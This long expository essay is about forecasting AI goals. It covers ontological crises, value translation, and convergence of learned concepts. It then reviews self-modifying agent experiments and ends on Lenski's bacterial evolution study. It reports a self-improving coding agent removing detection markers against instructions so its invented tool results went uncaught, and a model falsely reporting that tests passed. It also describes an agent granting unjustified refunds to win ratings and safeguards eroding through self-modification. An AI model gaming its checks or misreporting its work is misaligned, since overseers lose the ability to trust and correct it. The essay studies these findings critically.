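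A natural disaster could still destroy the institution before it had spread widely enough to survive one. An encounter with an equally powerful civilisation from elsewhere could also end it. The founders might deliberately allow later generations to revise the goals. Comparing copies of the AI wouldn't reveal a flaw in the original, because every copy would have it. Perfect copying also wouldn't help in an ontological crisis, when an agent's new understanding of the world no longer contains the things that its goal refers to.

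## What new knowledge does to an agent's goals

In an ontological crisis, an agent can keep the same wording for its goal and still behave differently, because the words no longer refer to anything in its world model. Arguments for goal preservation are little help here, because they assume the agent judges changes by its present goal, and that goal may no longer give a usable score to anything.

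People go through something similar. LessWrong's *Ontological crisis* gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God. Suppose a man has spent his life trying to do what God wants. When he stops believing, nobody has altered his goal, but he can no longer use it to decide what to do. He has to rebuild his aims to fit his new view of the world. A friend who knew his old goal perfectly might be unable to predict whether he will keep running the parish soup kitchen.

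### An agent that wants diamond

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* discusses an AI meant to make as much diamond as possible. The goal looks easy to define, because diamond is carbon in which each atom is bonded to four other carbon atoms. Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not what is inside them. The AI's world model represents each atom as a basic object with a type number (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The goal is a short program that counts the type-6 objects whose list contains exactly four type-6 objects.

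The AI then learns nuclear physics. Its new world model contains protons, neutrons and electrons, but no objects of type 6. If it runs the old counting program on the new model, the result is zero for every plan, whether the plan makes diamonds or burns them. The AI then has no reason to make any diamond, although a forecaster who knew its goal would have predicted that it would make a great deal.

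The result is different if the AI can't give up the idea that atoms are basic. Arbital describes an AI that considers only universes made of indivisible atoms. The simplest such universe that fits the new experiments contains a gigantic computer that simulates nuclear physics and feeds the results to the AI's sensors. The AI would try to increase the amount of diamond outside that computer, and it isn't obvious what this would lead it to do in our universe.

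Most people would expect a sensible agent to decide that a carbon atom is really a nucleus with six protons, plus its electrons, and keep pursuing its goal. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and reports that nobody has a formula for it. The agent also has to choose whether carbon-14 counts as carbon. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, and the old goal doesn't settle the question because the old model couldn't represent that difference. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. Biologists can describe a chimpanzee's brain in detail, but people still have to decide how much to care about a mind with some of the parts of a human one.

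In the diamond case, whether the AI accepts only carbon-12 or every kind of carbon hardly affects a coarse-grained prediction. About 99 per cent of the carbon on Earth is carbon-12, so the AI would make enormous amounts of diamond either way. The prediction depends far more on whether the AI rebinds its goal at all.

A commenter on Arbital's entry argues that the toy example creates the problem by encouraging programmers to define diamond by hand inside a fixed model. An AI that had learned from its observations what "diamond" refers to could use the same learning process again after its model of physics changed. This is a good objection for neural networks, since nobody writes their goals as counting programs. But a learned concept is only as definite as the examples it was learned from. In a discussion of *Implications of automated ontology identification*, the participants disagreed over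 whether "diamond" has a true boundary in every case. One of them thought it could be left open whether a diamond survives being taken apart molecule by molecule and reassembled.

An AI can also run into this problem when it finds a more efficient way to represent things it already knows about. According to Arbital, this is likely to happen much earlier than a discovery of new physics. A self-modifying system could change its representations in this way many times without making such a discovery.

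### Translating a goal into a new world model

How hard it is to carry a goal over depends on how the old terms relate to the new ones. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016) connects this with older questions in philosophy. Sometimes one theory reduces neatly to another, as when physicists identify the temperature of a gas with the average energy of its moving molecules. Sometimes many different arrangements of matter make up the same kind of thing, as with money, which can be metal, paper or a database entry. And sometimes the terms of two theories are incommensurable, meaning that neither set can be fully translated into the other.

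Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) proposes a method for finding the best-fitting translation between an agent's old and new world models. He represents each model as a machine with a finite number of hidden states. At each step, the agent acts, the machine moves to a new state, and the agent observes something that depends on that state. A table Tˣ gives the probabilities of moving between states after action x, and a table A gives the probabilities of each observation in each state. The old model has the tables T₀ˣ and A₀, and the new one has T₁ˣ and A₁. The agent's possible actions and observations stay the same, and only its beliefs about the hidden states change.

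A map φ then gives, for each new state s, the probability φ(r|s) that it corresponds to each old state r. If U₀ is the old utility function, the value of a new state is the average of the old values weighted by these probabilities:

U₁(s) = Σᵣ φ(r|s) U₀(r).

To find φ, de Blanc also uses a map in the other direction, which he writes φ⁻¹ although it may not be an exact inverse. Suppose the agent wants to predict the result of an action in the new model. It could translate its present state into the old model, predict the result there, and translate the answer back. With good maps, this detour gives nearly the same prediction as the new model does directly:

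φ⁻¹ T₀ˣ φ ≈ T₁ˣ.

The same should hold with the two models swapped, and both should predict similar observations. De Blanc scores each mismatch using a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions, adds up the scores, and has a program search for the pair of maps with the smallest total.

His test case is an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. It wants to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The best map the program found was this:

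| New square | Old square 1 | Old square 2 | Old square 3 | Old square 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The new right end gets a utility of 1 and every other square gets 0, so the agent walks to the right end, as expected. The answer is clear because the agent can see the ends, which gives both models the same fixed points.

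It is less clear which squares in the longer corridor correspond to the old middle ones. Suppose the goal had been to stand on the third of the four squares. That square was both third from the left and next to the right end, but in the longer corridor these are different squares. De Blanc's map gives the new third square a value of 0.496 and the fourth a value of 1, so the agent would go to the fourth, which is the wrong square for someone who had chosen the goal by counting from the left.

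Several maps can also fit equally well. The corridor looks the same from either end, so the mirror image of de Blanc's map, with 0.496 and 0.503 exchanged, has the same total mismatch. Suppose the agent wants to be in the left half of the old corridor and must choose between the new middle square and a coin toss that puts it on square 2 or square 4. The coin toss is worth 0.5. Under the original map the middle square is worth 0.503, so the agent prefers it, but under the mirror image it is worth 0.496, so the agent prefers the coin toss.

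Suppose an agent's old model has two rooms that look alike, and its only action takes it from one to the other. It wants to be in room A. Its new model also has two such rooms, 1 and 2. One map matches A with 1, another matches A with 2, and both predict every observation perfectly. De Blanc wants the map to depend only on the structure of the models, not on the labels of their states, so his criterion gives no reason to prefer either map. A record of which room the agent was in when it changed models could show which map is right, but the criterion doesn't use such a record. A forecaster who knew the old goal and both models exactly would still not know which room the agent would end up wanting.

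The search also adds some uncertainty. It starts from random maps and improves them in small steps. It got stuck at several different results, and de Blanc reported the best from ten runs. An agent that searched only once might adopt a worse translation, so its later goal could depend on where the search started. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models.

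An agent can avoid the crisis if its goal refers only to its own sensor readings, because the possible readings stay the same even when its theories change. Such a goal would be easier to forecast, but people usually want an AI to change the world, not its own readings. As Arbital points out, an AI that wanted to see pictures of diamonds could take control of its webcam and show itself pictures.

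### Whether capable learners share concepts

If different learners tend to arrive at the same concepts, a new world model will usually contain an obvious counterpart for whatever the old goal referred to. John Wentworth's *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) gives a reason to expect such convergence. Wentworth argues that for most physical systems, only a little information about the system matters far away from it. A gear contains many vibrating atoms, but predicting the rest of the gearbox requires only the gear's angle. When balls bounce around in a box, chaos soon makes their starting positions useless for prediction, and only the number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box still matter. The hypothesis is that human concepts are mostly summaries of this kind, and that many different kinds of mind will learn roughly the same ones.

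Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove part of this in *Natural Latents*. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them by different hidden quantities. Each agent's quantity has to account for the whole connection between the observations, so that once it is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. Alice's quantity is a "natural latent" if she could also work it out from either observation alone. Temperature is their standard example. Two distant parts of a gas at equilibrium have the same temperature, so either part is enough to determine it, and once the temperature is known, the details of one part give no information about the details of the other.

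They show that if Alice's quantity is a natural latent, then Bob's quantity determines it, whatever Bob's theory is. Bob's quantity explains the whole connection between the two observations, so it must contain everything they have in common. That includes the temperature, because either observation reveals it. Bob could therefore calculate the temperature from his quantity even if he had never heard of temperature. They also prove that no weaker condition would guarantee this, because Bob's hidden quantity might be X₁ or X₂. If the conditions hold only approximately, the results do too.

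In a forecast, the theorem's Alice and Bob can be the same AI before and after a discovery. De Blanc worried about an agent that learned classical physics, had the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, and then switched to quantum mechanics, in which atoms aren't basic objects. The theorem implies that the new model must still determine the temperature if both models make the same predictions about the relevant observations, even if they agree about nothing else. But some systems have no natural latents, and the theorem shows only that the agent could recover its old concept, not that its goal would still refer to that concept.

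Everyday experience gives the hypothesis some support. In a discussion of his post, Wentworth pointed out that people who saw cells in wood under a microscope had learned more about the same trees and didn't conclude that trees were something else. Other participants doubted that the useful concepts are unique. Traditional Polynesian navigators steer by imagining a third island and tracking its position against the stars. Some Western anthropologists thought the island was a refuge for emergencies, although the navigators sometimes made it up. Both groups knew the sea and had much the same brains, but they had different tasks and tools. Another participant expected "tree" to be a natural concept but thought that "justice" might depend heavily on human instincts and evolutionary history. If that is right, an AI's goal of growing trees would survive new knowledge more predictably than a goal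 of treating people justly.

### Evidence from neural networks

Researchers can test the idea on trained networks by comparing their representations, the lists of numbers that the networks compute from each input. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) report in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that as vision models and language models get larger, the distances between items in their representations become more alike. For example, if a vision model puts a photograph of a cat close to one of a tiger and far from one of a bridge, a large language model will tend to arrange the captions similarly. The researchers suggest that the models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they compare to Plato's idea of a perfect reality behind appearances.

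Some of this convergence comes from how researchers measured it. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger networks can look more alike even when their representations are unrelated. Many measures of overall similarity rise by chance when each representation contains many numbers compared with the number of items tested. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers to compare, and two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so deeper networks have more chances of a lucky match.

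To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items, so that photographs went with the wrong captions, measured how much similarity appeared by chance, and counted only similarity above that level. Most of the apparent convergence in overall structure then disappeared. The networks still matched in which items were each other's nearest neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were. The measure of shared neighbours was less misleading to begin with, because when researchers compare the k nearest neighbours of each of n items, the overlap expected by chance is only k/(n − 1), or 1 per cent for ten neighbours and 1,001 items.

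This is useful to a forecaster, though less so than the original claim. Two world models might both place a strange new stone closer to diamond than to anything else, but differ in how close they place it, and so in whether it is close enough to count as diamond.

Other researchers disagree mainly about what causes the alignment. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but argues that the models alone are unlikely to explain it fully, because a representation also depends on the data. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that the representations align but rejects the conclusion that they reveal a reality more fundamental than the data. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that some of the alignment may be spurious correlation. More simply, today's models may share concepts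 because they learn mostly from the same sources, namely photographs, text and code that people made. A system that learned from its own experiments might drift away from those concepts.

Most of these comparisons also concern pictures and text, but an agent's plans depend on its beliefs about what its actions will do. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes convergence in models that predict the effects of actions as largely unexplored. Even complete agreement on concepts would not reveal an agent's goal, because agents with the same concepts can want different things.

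### When a concept comes apart

Stuart Armstrong expects many concepts to break up as conditions change, and calls this model splintering. The ideal gas law, for instance, is the same for every gas, but a more accurate law depends on which gas is in the container. Similarly, a goal that was clear in the old model may have several reasonable versions in the new one.

In one of his examples, an AI learns in a place where every object is either a red, smooth, dark cube or a blue, furry, glowing egg. People want it to count the red objects. It could learn any reward function of the form

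R = a·red + b·smooth + c·cube + d·dark, where a + b + c + d = 1.

Each feature counts as 1 if the object has it and 0 if not. Every such function gives 1 for the cubes and 0 for the eggs, so nobody could tell the functions apart by watching the AI's choices there. One of them has a = −1, b = ½, c = 1 and d = ½, which gets the colour backwards. When the AI first meets a blue, smooth, dark cube, this function values it at 2, although people would value it at 0.

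New detail doesn't always make a goal ambiguous. If the AI learns that some of the cubes are reddish purple, every sensible version of the goal still gives the same count. Ambiguity arises when features that always went together begin to appear separately. An observer who knows the training conditions can therefore predict where a goal is likely to become ambiguous, but not which version the AI will adopt.

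The order in which the AI learns things can matter too. Suppose it can see only colour at first and enters a world where colour and shape vary independently. It will keep counting red objects, and when it later learns to see shapes, it has no reason to switch to cubes. But if it learns about shape at the same time as it enters the wider world, with only its training to guide it, it may count either. Two systems with the same training and the same final knowledge could therefore end up with different goals.

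Armstrong suggests building an AI that becomes cautious, or asks people, when reasonable versions of its goal disagree. Its behaviour in those cases would be easy to forecast, because it would stop and ask. But it would still need to recognise whom to ask. Arbital warns that if the AI also defines a programmer in terms of carbon atoms, the same crisis could occur with that definition.

### Goals that develop with knowledge

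Some people think it is a mistake to expect a fixed goal. Gillis (2016), in *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises*, argues that people get through changes of world view remarkably well because their goals are imperfect and their sense of self is fragile. An AI that held rigidly to making paperclips could not carry out the radical inquiry needed to understand people or exploit an unexpected scientific discovery, so people could notice and destroy it in time. To become dangerous, it would first have to drift to some other goal. Gillis doesn't find this very comforting, since the new goal might be just as alien.

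If this is right, forecasters can rule out a universe full of paperclips but can't say what would take its place. But the argument depends on the doubtful assumption that radical inquiry loosens an agent's goals. People seldom translate their values into physics. They still think in terms of friends, pain and houses, and use physics for tasks such as building a bridge. An AI could likewise learn quantum mechanics and still think of paperclips as bits of bent wire.

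A case from the discussion of Wentworth's post shows more clearly how values can develop. American law traditionally gave landowners control of everything above their land, to "an indefinite extent, upwards". After the invention of the aeroplane, this would have allowed any farmer to forbid flights overhead, so the law changed. The change made fast travel possible and took little from landowners that they cared about. Nobody arrived at it by looking for the most faithful translation of "ownership". In 1900, someone who knew what people wanted land for, and how much they would value fast travel, could have predicted the outcome better than someone who knew only the legal definition, which implied that landowners could keep aircraft out.

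To forecast values of this kind, an observer needs to know an agent's other concerns and how it weighs them when they conflict. The observer can also easily mistake a new method for a new goal. Suppose an AI cares only about two particular people. Once it learns economics, it may start working for general prosperity, because that helps them both. It would still abandon everyone else as soon as their interests conflicted with those of the two, but an observer might conclude that it had come to care about everyone.

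Gillis also asks whether there are universal attractors, values that many different minds would drift towards as they learned more. If so, an observer could predict where an agent's values would end up without knowing where they started. If not, the agent's values will depend partly on what it discovers, and by Popper's argument nobody can predict those discoveries.

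## Experiments with AI systems that modify themselves

The theorems about goal preservation describe idealised agents that foresee the effects of their changes, but real self-modifying systems mostly work by trial and error. In 2025 and 2026, researchers let such systems rewrite their own tools, memories, workflows and weights, and measured how the systems' abilities and some of their safeguards changed.

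### A program that edits its own code

For most changes to a real AI system, nobody can produce the proof that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues replaced the proof with a test. Their system starts with a single coding agent, which consists of a language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. It then repeats four steps:

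1. Pick an agent from an archive, which at first holds only the original. Agents with high scores and few offspring have the best chance, but any agent may come up.
2. Have that agent read the logs of its own test results and propose a new feature for itself.
3. Have it write the feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. Test the new agent on programming tasks, and add it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

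The language model stays the same throughout, so the system changes its tools and workflow but not its weights.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of problems in existing software, compared with 20 per cent for the original. In a separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14 to 38 per cent on the 50 tasks that guided the search, but only from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark. The full benchmark is the better guide, because when dozens of agents take the same short test, the top scorer usually does well partly through luck, which doesn't carry over to new tasks.

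The researchers chose the loop and the tests but did not specify the improvements. The agents gave themselves tools to view selected lines of a file and to replace a piece of text without overwriting the rest. They also began to attempt a task several times, learning from earlier attempts, and to have a language model choose the best solution. An experienced programmer could probably have guessed some of this, since the original tools were deliberately crude. It was harder to foresee which version of an idea would work. One agent built an elaborate editing tool with separate modes for lines and words, while another added a simple command that replaces a passage if it occurs exactly once. A burst of further improvements built on the simple command.

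Progress toward the best agent was also uneven. Two of its ancestors scored worse than their own parents, and the improvement came later. When the researchers removed the archive and always modified the latest working agent, a bad change made later progress harder. When they had the original agent make all the changes, the gains soon tapered off.

Forecasters should be careful with the rising curve in such an experiment. The archive keeps the old agents, so its best score can never fall, and only the size and duration of the rise are evidence about self-improvement. Testing the finished agent with a different language model gives better evidence. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19 per cent of a set of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5 per cent. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the scores were 23 and 33 per cent. The improvements were real, but how much they helped depended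 heavily on the model.

### A perfect score without a solution

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked the system to fix a fault in the language model. During long tasks, Claude sometimes wrote an imaginary command and result instead of using a tool. In one case it reported that six software tests had passed when it hadn't run any.

To detect when the model was imitating a tool instead of using one, the researchers had the program add special markers to its record of every genuine tool use. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool. An agent could score up to 2 points, and over 150 rounds one agent reached 1.67 by improving the records and deleting invented results. Another reached 2.0 after only two modifications by removing the markers, although its instructions told it not to change them. The model still invented results, but the detector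 could no longer catch them.

This doesn't show that the agent wanted to deceive anyone. The search keeps changes that score well, so it would have kept this one whether the agent meant to disable the detector or did so while tidying the code. The general failure was easy to predict. Zhang and colleagues relate it to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. They had even hidden the detector's code from the agents, because cheating was more common when the agents could read it. But they did not foresee this particular failure well enough to prevent it.

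### Whether the improvement continues

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two later systems. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by the performance of whole family lines of agents, and Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a task.

These systems still rely on procedures that people designed. Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning*, argue that fixed procedures limit how far an agent can improve, and that an agent also needs to evaluate and adapt how it learns. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, uses a fixed procedure to turn test results into instructions for the next change. This suits programming, where getting better at the test also means getting better at modifying code. Getting better at writing poetry would not help an agent modify its code in this way.

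In *Hyperagents* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues put the part that solves tasks and the part that makes modifications into one program, and let the system edit both. On Polyglot it improved about as much as its predecessor, from 8.4 to 26.7 per cent on the full benchmark. They also had it predict whether conferences had accepted or rejected scientific papers. Its accuracy rose from 0 to 71 per cent, but this exaggerates the gain. The original agent scored 0 because its answers were in the wrong format, and random guessing would get about half right.

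The system also created a program to track its scores and a memory to record why changes had worked. It wrote in one entry that an earlier version had rejected too many papers, and in a later one that a correction had gone too far, so the agent accepted 94 per cent of papers and its accuracy fell to 52 per cent.

To test whether skill at self-improvement carries over to a new task, the researchers took agents that had evolved on paper review and robot control and gave them the task of grading solutions to mathematics problems. The table shows the median accuracy over five runs for each arrangement.

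| What the system started with | Could it change its modifying part? | Rounds | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | No | 50 | 0% |
| Evolved task-solving part only | No | 50 | 10% |
| Evolved modifying part only | No | 50 | 62% |
| Both evolved parts | No | 50 | 63% |
| Original agent | Yes | 200 | 61% |
| Both evolved parts | Yes | 200 | 64% |

The first four rows are good evidence that the system had learned something general about making improvements. But after 200 rounds the head start gave an advantage of only three percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The evolved agents also did hardly better after 200 rounds than the similar agents that had stopped at 50. The system seems to have reached a limit sooner rather than made improvements that compounded, and the unchanging language model may set that limit. When the researchers started from a grading program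 that experts had designed, 200 rounds raised its accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1 to 60.1 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues say that their results don't establish unlimited or self-accelerating improvement. The tasks, language model and evaluation method stayed fixed, and in the main experiments the rule for choosing which agents to modify did too. In terms of Burtsev's model, the experiments show that one generation's gains can help the next, but not that these gains outpace the growing difficulty of further progress.

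### Safeguards that wear away

A rising score doesn't show what else has changed in an agent. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), Shao, Ren and colleagues looked for misevolution, an unintended and harmful change caused by an agent's self-improvement. They studied changes to weights, memory, workflow and tools.

One experiment on changes to a model's weights used Absolute-Zero, a method in which a language model sets itself programming problems and trains on its attempts to solve them. Two small models trained this way for 200 steps, and every 10 steps they were tested on how often they responded safely to harmful requests. The rate of safe responses fell gradually, even though the problems the models set themselves contained nothing openly harmful. A different agent that operates a computer refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites before it trained itself, but did neither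 afterwards.

Memory can have a similar effect without any change to the weights. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent built on Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-480B model work through SWE-bench for three rounds and write down strategies it could reuse. The agent refused 99.4 per cent of requests for harmful code without these notes, but only 54.4 per cent with them. The share of requests that yielded harmful code rose less, from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent.

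The researchers ran an agent in a simulated customer-service job for 100 rounds and gave it ten test questions after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it abruptly became much less safe. According to the logs, between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and then begun to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings. The test results from the first 50 rounds gave no reason to expect this change.

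The workflow experiment used a program that rearranges the steps an agent follows in order to raise its score on programming tasks. After 20 rounds, the agent refused 5.6 per cent of requests for harmful code, down from 36.3 per cent. The new workflow looked harmless. It made three separate attempts at each task and selected the best, which tended to be the most detailed. If the attempts were independent and the last step never selected a refusal when another attempt had complied, the agent would refuse only when all three attempts did, which would happen 0.363³ of the time, or about 5 per cent. The close match may be partly luck, since three attempts by the same model are unlikely to be independent. Still, someone who had seen the new workflow could have predicted a large drop in refusals without running it.

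The tests of tools used 25 pairs of tasks. In one pair, an agent writes a tool for unpacking compressed files, then has to unpack a file that may try to overwrite part of the operating system. Across eight leading models, an average of 65.5 per cent of the second tasks ended unsafely, either because the tool had a flaw or because the agent used a sound tool carelessly. In another test, agents had to decide whether to adopt software from the internet that contained hidden malicious code. The most cautious model refused only 7.3 per cent of the time. These figures are worrying but are weaker evidence of drift, because they mostly reflect ordinary carelessness whose effects last once the agent saves the tool.

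Simple countermeasures helped only partly. When the researchers told the coding agent to treat its notes as references instead of rules, its refusal rate recovered from 54.4 to 66.9 per cent. Further safety training raised the share of safe responses in one Absolute-Zero model from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its starting level.

All of these experiments were short and used models from mid-2025 or earlier. They also measured safety with standard tests, which are a poor measure of goals. An agent may stop refusing harmful requests because its notes distract it from the danger, even though its goals haven't changed. It could also keep refusing them while its goals changed in some other way. So misevolution shows that self-modification can remove behaviour people care about, but it is only indirect evidence about whether goals are preserved.

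### Repeating the tests on newer models

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, February 2026) reports similar memory and tool tests on 11 newer models. The memory tests used ten cases in each of four fields. Each case gave the agent a list of past actions and the feedback they had received, followed by a new request. The table shows the average share of unsafe responses across all 11 models.

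| Field | Without memories | With memories |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 48% | 81% |
| Customer service | 1% | 89% |
| Medicine | 0% | 64% |
| Finance | 1% | 32% |

Ten of the 11 models became less safe. The exception, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave no unsafe response in any field, with or without the memories. The effect is therefore avoidable, although newer models were not generally immune to it.

Several of the same researchers worked on both studies, so this isn't an independent confirmation. They also designed the cases, including the misleading experiences, so the tests show what agents do once they have such memories, but not how often agents would collect them in ordinary work.

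Without a warning, every model adopted malicious software in more than 80 per cent of cases. When Liu and colleagues added a reminder that outside code might be unsafe, the rate fell to about 3 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but stayed at 89 per cent for Seed-OSS-36B, a smaller model from ByteDance. A forecaster who knew only that agents would gather tools from the internet could not have predicted which of these results would occur.

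### The claim that closed systems must drift

In *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026), Wang, Li and colleagues make a much stronger claim. They argue that no society of AI agents can keep evolving, remain closed to outside correction and stay safe. (Moltbook is a social network on which AI agents write posts and reply to one another.)

They describe a system after t rounds by the probability P(z) that it will produce each possible text z. They compare this with π(z), the probability that an ideally safe system would produce the same text. The distance between the two is

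D = Σ π(z) log(π(z)/P(z)),

where the sum covers all possible texts. D is 0 when the system matches the ideal, and it becomes large when the system hardly ever produces texts that the ideal system would often produce.

In each round, the system generates N texts, may filter them by its own standards, and trains on the result. The system is closed if its next state depends only on its present state, with no new information about π. A standard theorem of information theory implies that a closed system can't gain information about human values. But the amount of information could stay the same, so the theorem doesn't prove that the system will get worse.

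The argument for decline depends on sampling. If the system gives a certain kind of safe response with probability p, the chance that this response is missing from N samples is (1 − p)^N. If it occurs once in a thousand texts, this chance is 37 per cent when N is 1,000, but less than one in 20,000 when N is 10,000. Wang and colleagues assume that when a response and everything similar to it are missing from the training data, the system becomes less likely to give it. The response is then more likely to be missing next time, and D grows.

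This could happen, but the theorem requires more than a closed system. It assumes that there is a single ideal π, that nothing else preserves the missing behaviour, and that some important kind of safe response has already become so rare that it is often absent from the N samples. Wang and colleagues don't prove that safe responses must become that rare in a closed system. In their formal result, closed systems "typically" become less safe, although elsewhere they call the decline inevitable.

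A closed system can also keep information about its starting point. The institution that Finnveden and his co-authors imagined would do so with its saved copies, and Wang and colleagues suggest returning to an earlier safe version. This limits how far the system can evolve, but it shows that the danger comes from training only on the latest output, not from isolation alone. D also counts harmless changes. A system that answered every question with the same polite refusal would be very far from π, but useless rather than dangerous.

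Their experiments used a small model, Qwen3-8B, for 20 rounds. In one system, one agent wrote questions, another answered them, and both learned from the results. The average harmfulness of the system's responses under attack rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a 1-to-5 scale, and its answers to factual questions became less truthful. A second system, which stored summaries of conversations instead of retraining, became vulnerable more slowly but lost truthfulness faster. These results fit the theory, but the researchers did not run the same systems with outside correction, so the experiments can't show that isolation caused the decline.

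The examples from Moltbook are weaker evidence. In one, agents elaborated an invented religion called Crustafarianism instead of pointing out that it was nonsense. The researchers picked out such conversations as illustrations, and they show agents playing along with a joke rather than models retraining on their own output. Liu and colleagues also let agents interact on Moltbook and change their own configurations, and concluded that this may not make the agents less safe.

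The harmfulness scores also come from a deliberate attack that tries to force the model to answer harmful requests. They measure how well a system resists an attacker rather than how often it goes wrong when people use it as intended. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey that draws on 683 papers, points out that a single successful path is enough to show that an attack works. Estimating how often harmless self-improvement leads to harm would require a representative sample of ordinary use, and none of these studies has one.

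Chen and colleagues do take seriously the possibility of drift without an attacker. An agent that keeps whatever has worked may apply it where it is unsafe, as the customer-service agent did with refunds. They present this as a possible mechanism and do not claim that usefulness and safety must conflict. They call for tests that follow a system through many changes and check whether a harmful influence returns after it is removed.

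### How much of the drift was predictable

Safety fell in most of these before-and-after comparisons. There was good reason to expect this, since the systems kept changes that improved performance on a task or won good feedback, and nothing in that process rewarded refusing harmful requests. Unrewarded behaviour can disappear by accident, and it will disappear faster if it prevents a higher score. A forecaster who knew only how a system selected its changes could have named the safeguards at risk.

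However, the apparent regularity comes partly from the starting points. An agent that refuses 99.4 per cent of harmful requests has almost no room to improve, so nearly any change will be a fall. The researchers were also looking for harm, and chose or built tests that were likely to reveal it. Zhang and colleagues found no harmful or malicious behaviour among the agents of their main Darwin Gödel Machine runs, but they monitored the agents rather than running comparable safety tests. The evidence therefore supports predicting that unrewarded safeguards are at risk, but not that they will always wear away.

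The size and timing of the changes were much harder to predict. The refusal rate fell by 45 percentage points in one system and 31 in another. Retraining weakened safeguards gradually, which would have given an observer some warning, but a single well-rated refund was enough to change an agent that relied on its memory. Even the direction is uncertain over longer periods, because the longest of these runs lasted only a few hundred steps.

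None of the experiments tested the kind of agent that Everitt and colleagues studied, which judges every change by its current goal. The Darwin Gödel Machine kept or discarded agents according to a benchmark, regardless of any preferences the agents had. A system that understood its changes well enough to choose among them might protect its safeguards if it valued them, or deliberately remove them if it didn't. The gradual decline seen in small models would be a poor guide to how quickly such a system could remove them.

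## What long evolution experiments show

The experiments on self-modifying AI ran for a few hundred steps at most, too few to tell whether improvement eventually stops. Biologists have watched evolving bacteria for much longer. In 1988 Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of *Escherichia coli* from one ancestral strain, and they had reached 73,500 generations when the laboratory froze them because of the COVID-19 pandemic (Kokko 2021, *The stagnation paradox*). Because all twelve had the same start and the same surroundings, biologists can also see how much of their evolution repeats, which nobody can do with the history of AI.

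### Twelve flasks

*What is adaptation by natural selection?* (Lenski, 2017) describes a deliberately simple routine. Each population of bacteria lives in a flask of liquid containing a little glucose. Every day, researchers move 1 per cent of it to fresh liquid, where the cells multiply about a hundredfold until the glucose runs out. That takes about 6.6 doublings, or generations. The bacteria reproduce asexually and can't pick up genes from other bacteria, so anything new has to come from random mutations in their own DNA. The researchers also freeze samples at regular intervals. The frozen cells stay alive, so bacteria can later compete against their ancestors.

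To measure fitness, the researchers mix an evolved population with the ancestor and count the cells of each kind before and after they grow together. A harmless genetic marker makes one kind form red colonies and the other white ones. Relative fitness is

w = ln(E₁/E₀) / ln(A₁/A₀),

where E₀ and E₁ are the numbers of evolved cells at the start and the end, and A₀ and A₁ are the numbers of ancestral cells. If the ancestor doubles four times while the evolved bacteria double seven times, w is 7/4, or 1.75.

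After 50,000 generations a typical population had a fitness of about 1.7. This figure describes how well the evolved bacteria do against one particular competitor in one particular environment. Kokko warns that people often misread it to mean that the bacteria grow 70 per cent faster alone in a flask. They are larger than their ancestors, and a flask of them ends the day with fewer cells.

### A ceiling or no ceiling

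Fitness rose quickly at first and then more and more slowly, which might suggest that it was approaching a limit. In 2013 Michael Wiser and colleagues fitted two curves to 50,000 generations of data. One is a hyperbola,

w = 1 + 0.7007t/(t + 4431),

where t is the number of generations. The fraction t/(t + 4431) gets closer and closer to 1, so fitness can never exceed 1.7007. The other is a power law,

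w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.0950.

This curve has no upper limit. Once t is large, each tenfold increase in time multiplies fitness by about 1.24, so fitness keeps rising, but more and more slowly.

For generation 60,000, the hyperbola gives 1 + 0.7007 × 60,000/64,431, which is 1.6525. The power law gives 310^0.0950, which is 1.7246.

| Generation | Fitness by the hyperbola | Fitness by the power law |
|---|---|---|
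| 40,000 | 1.631 | 1.660 |
| 50,000 | 1.644 | 1.695 |
| 60,000 | 1.653 | 1.725 |
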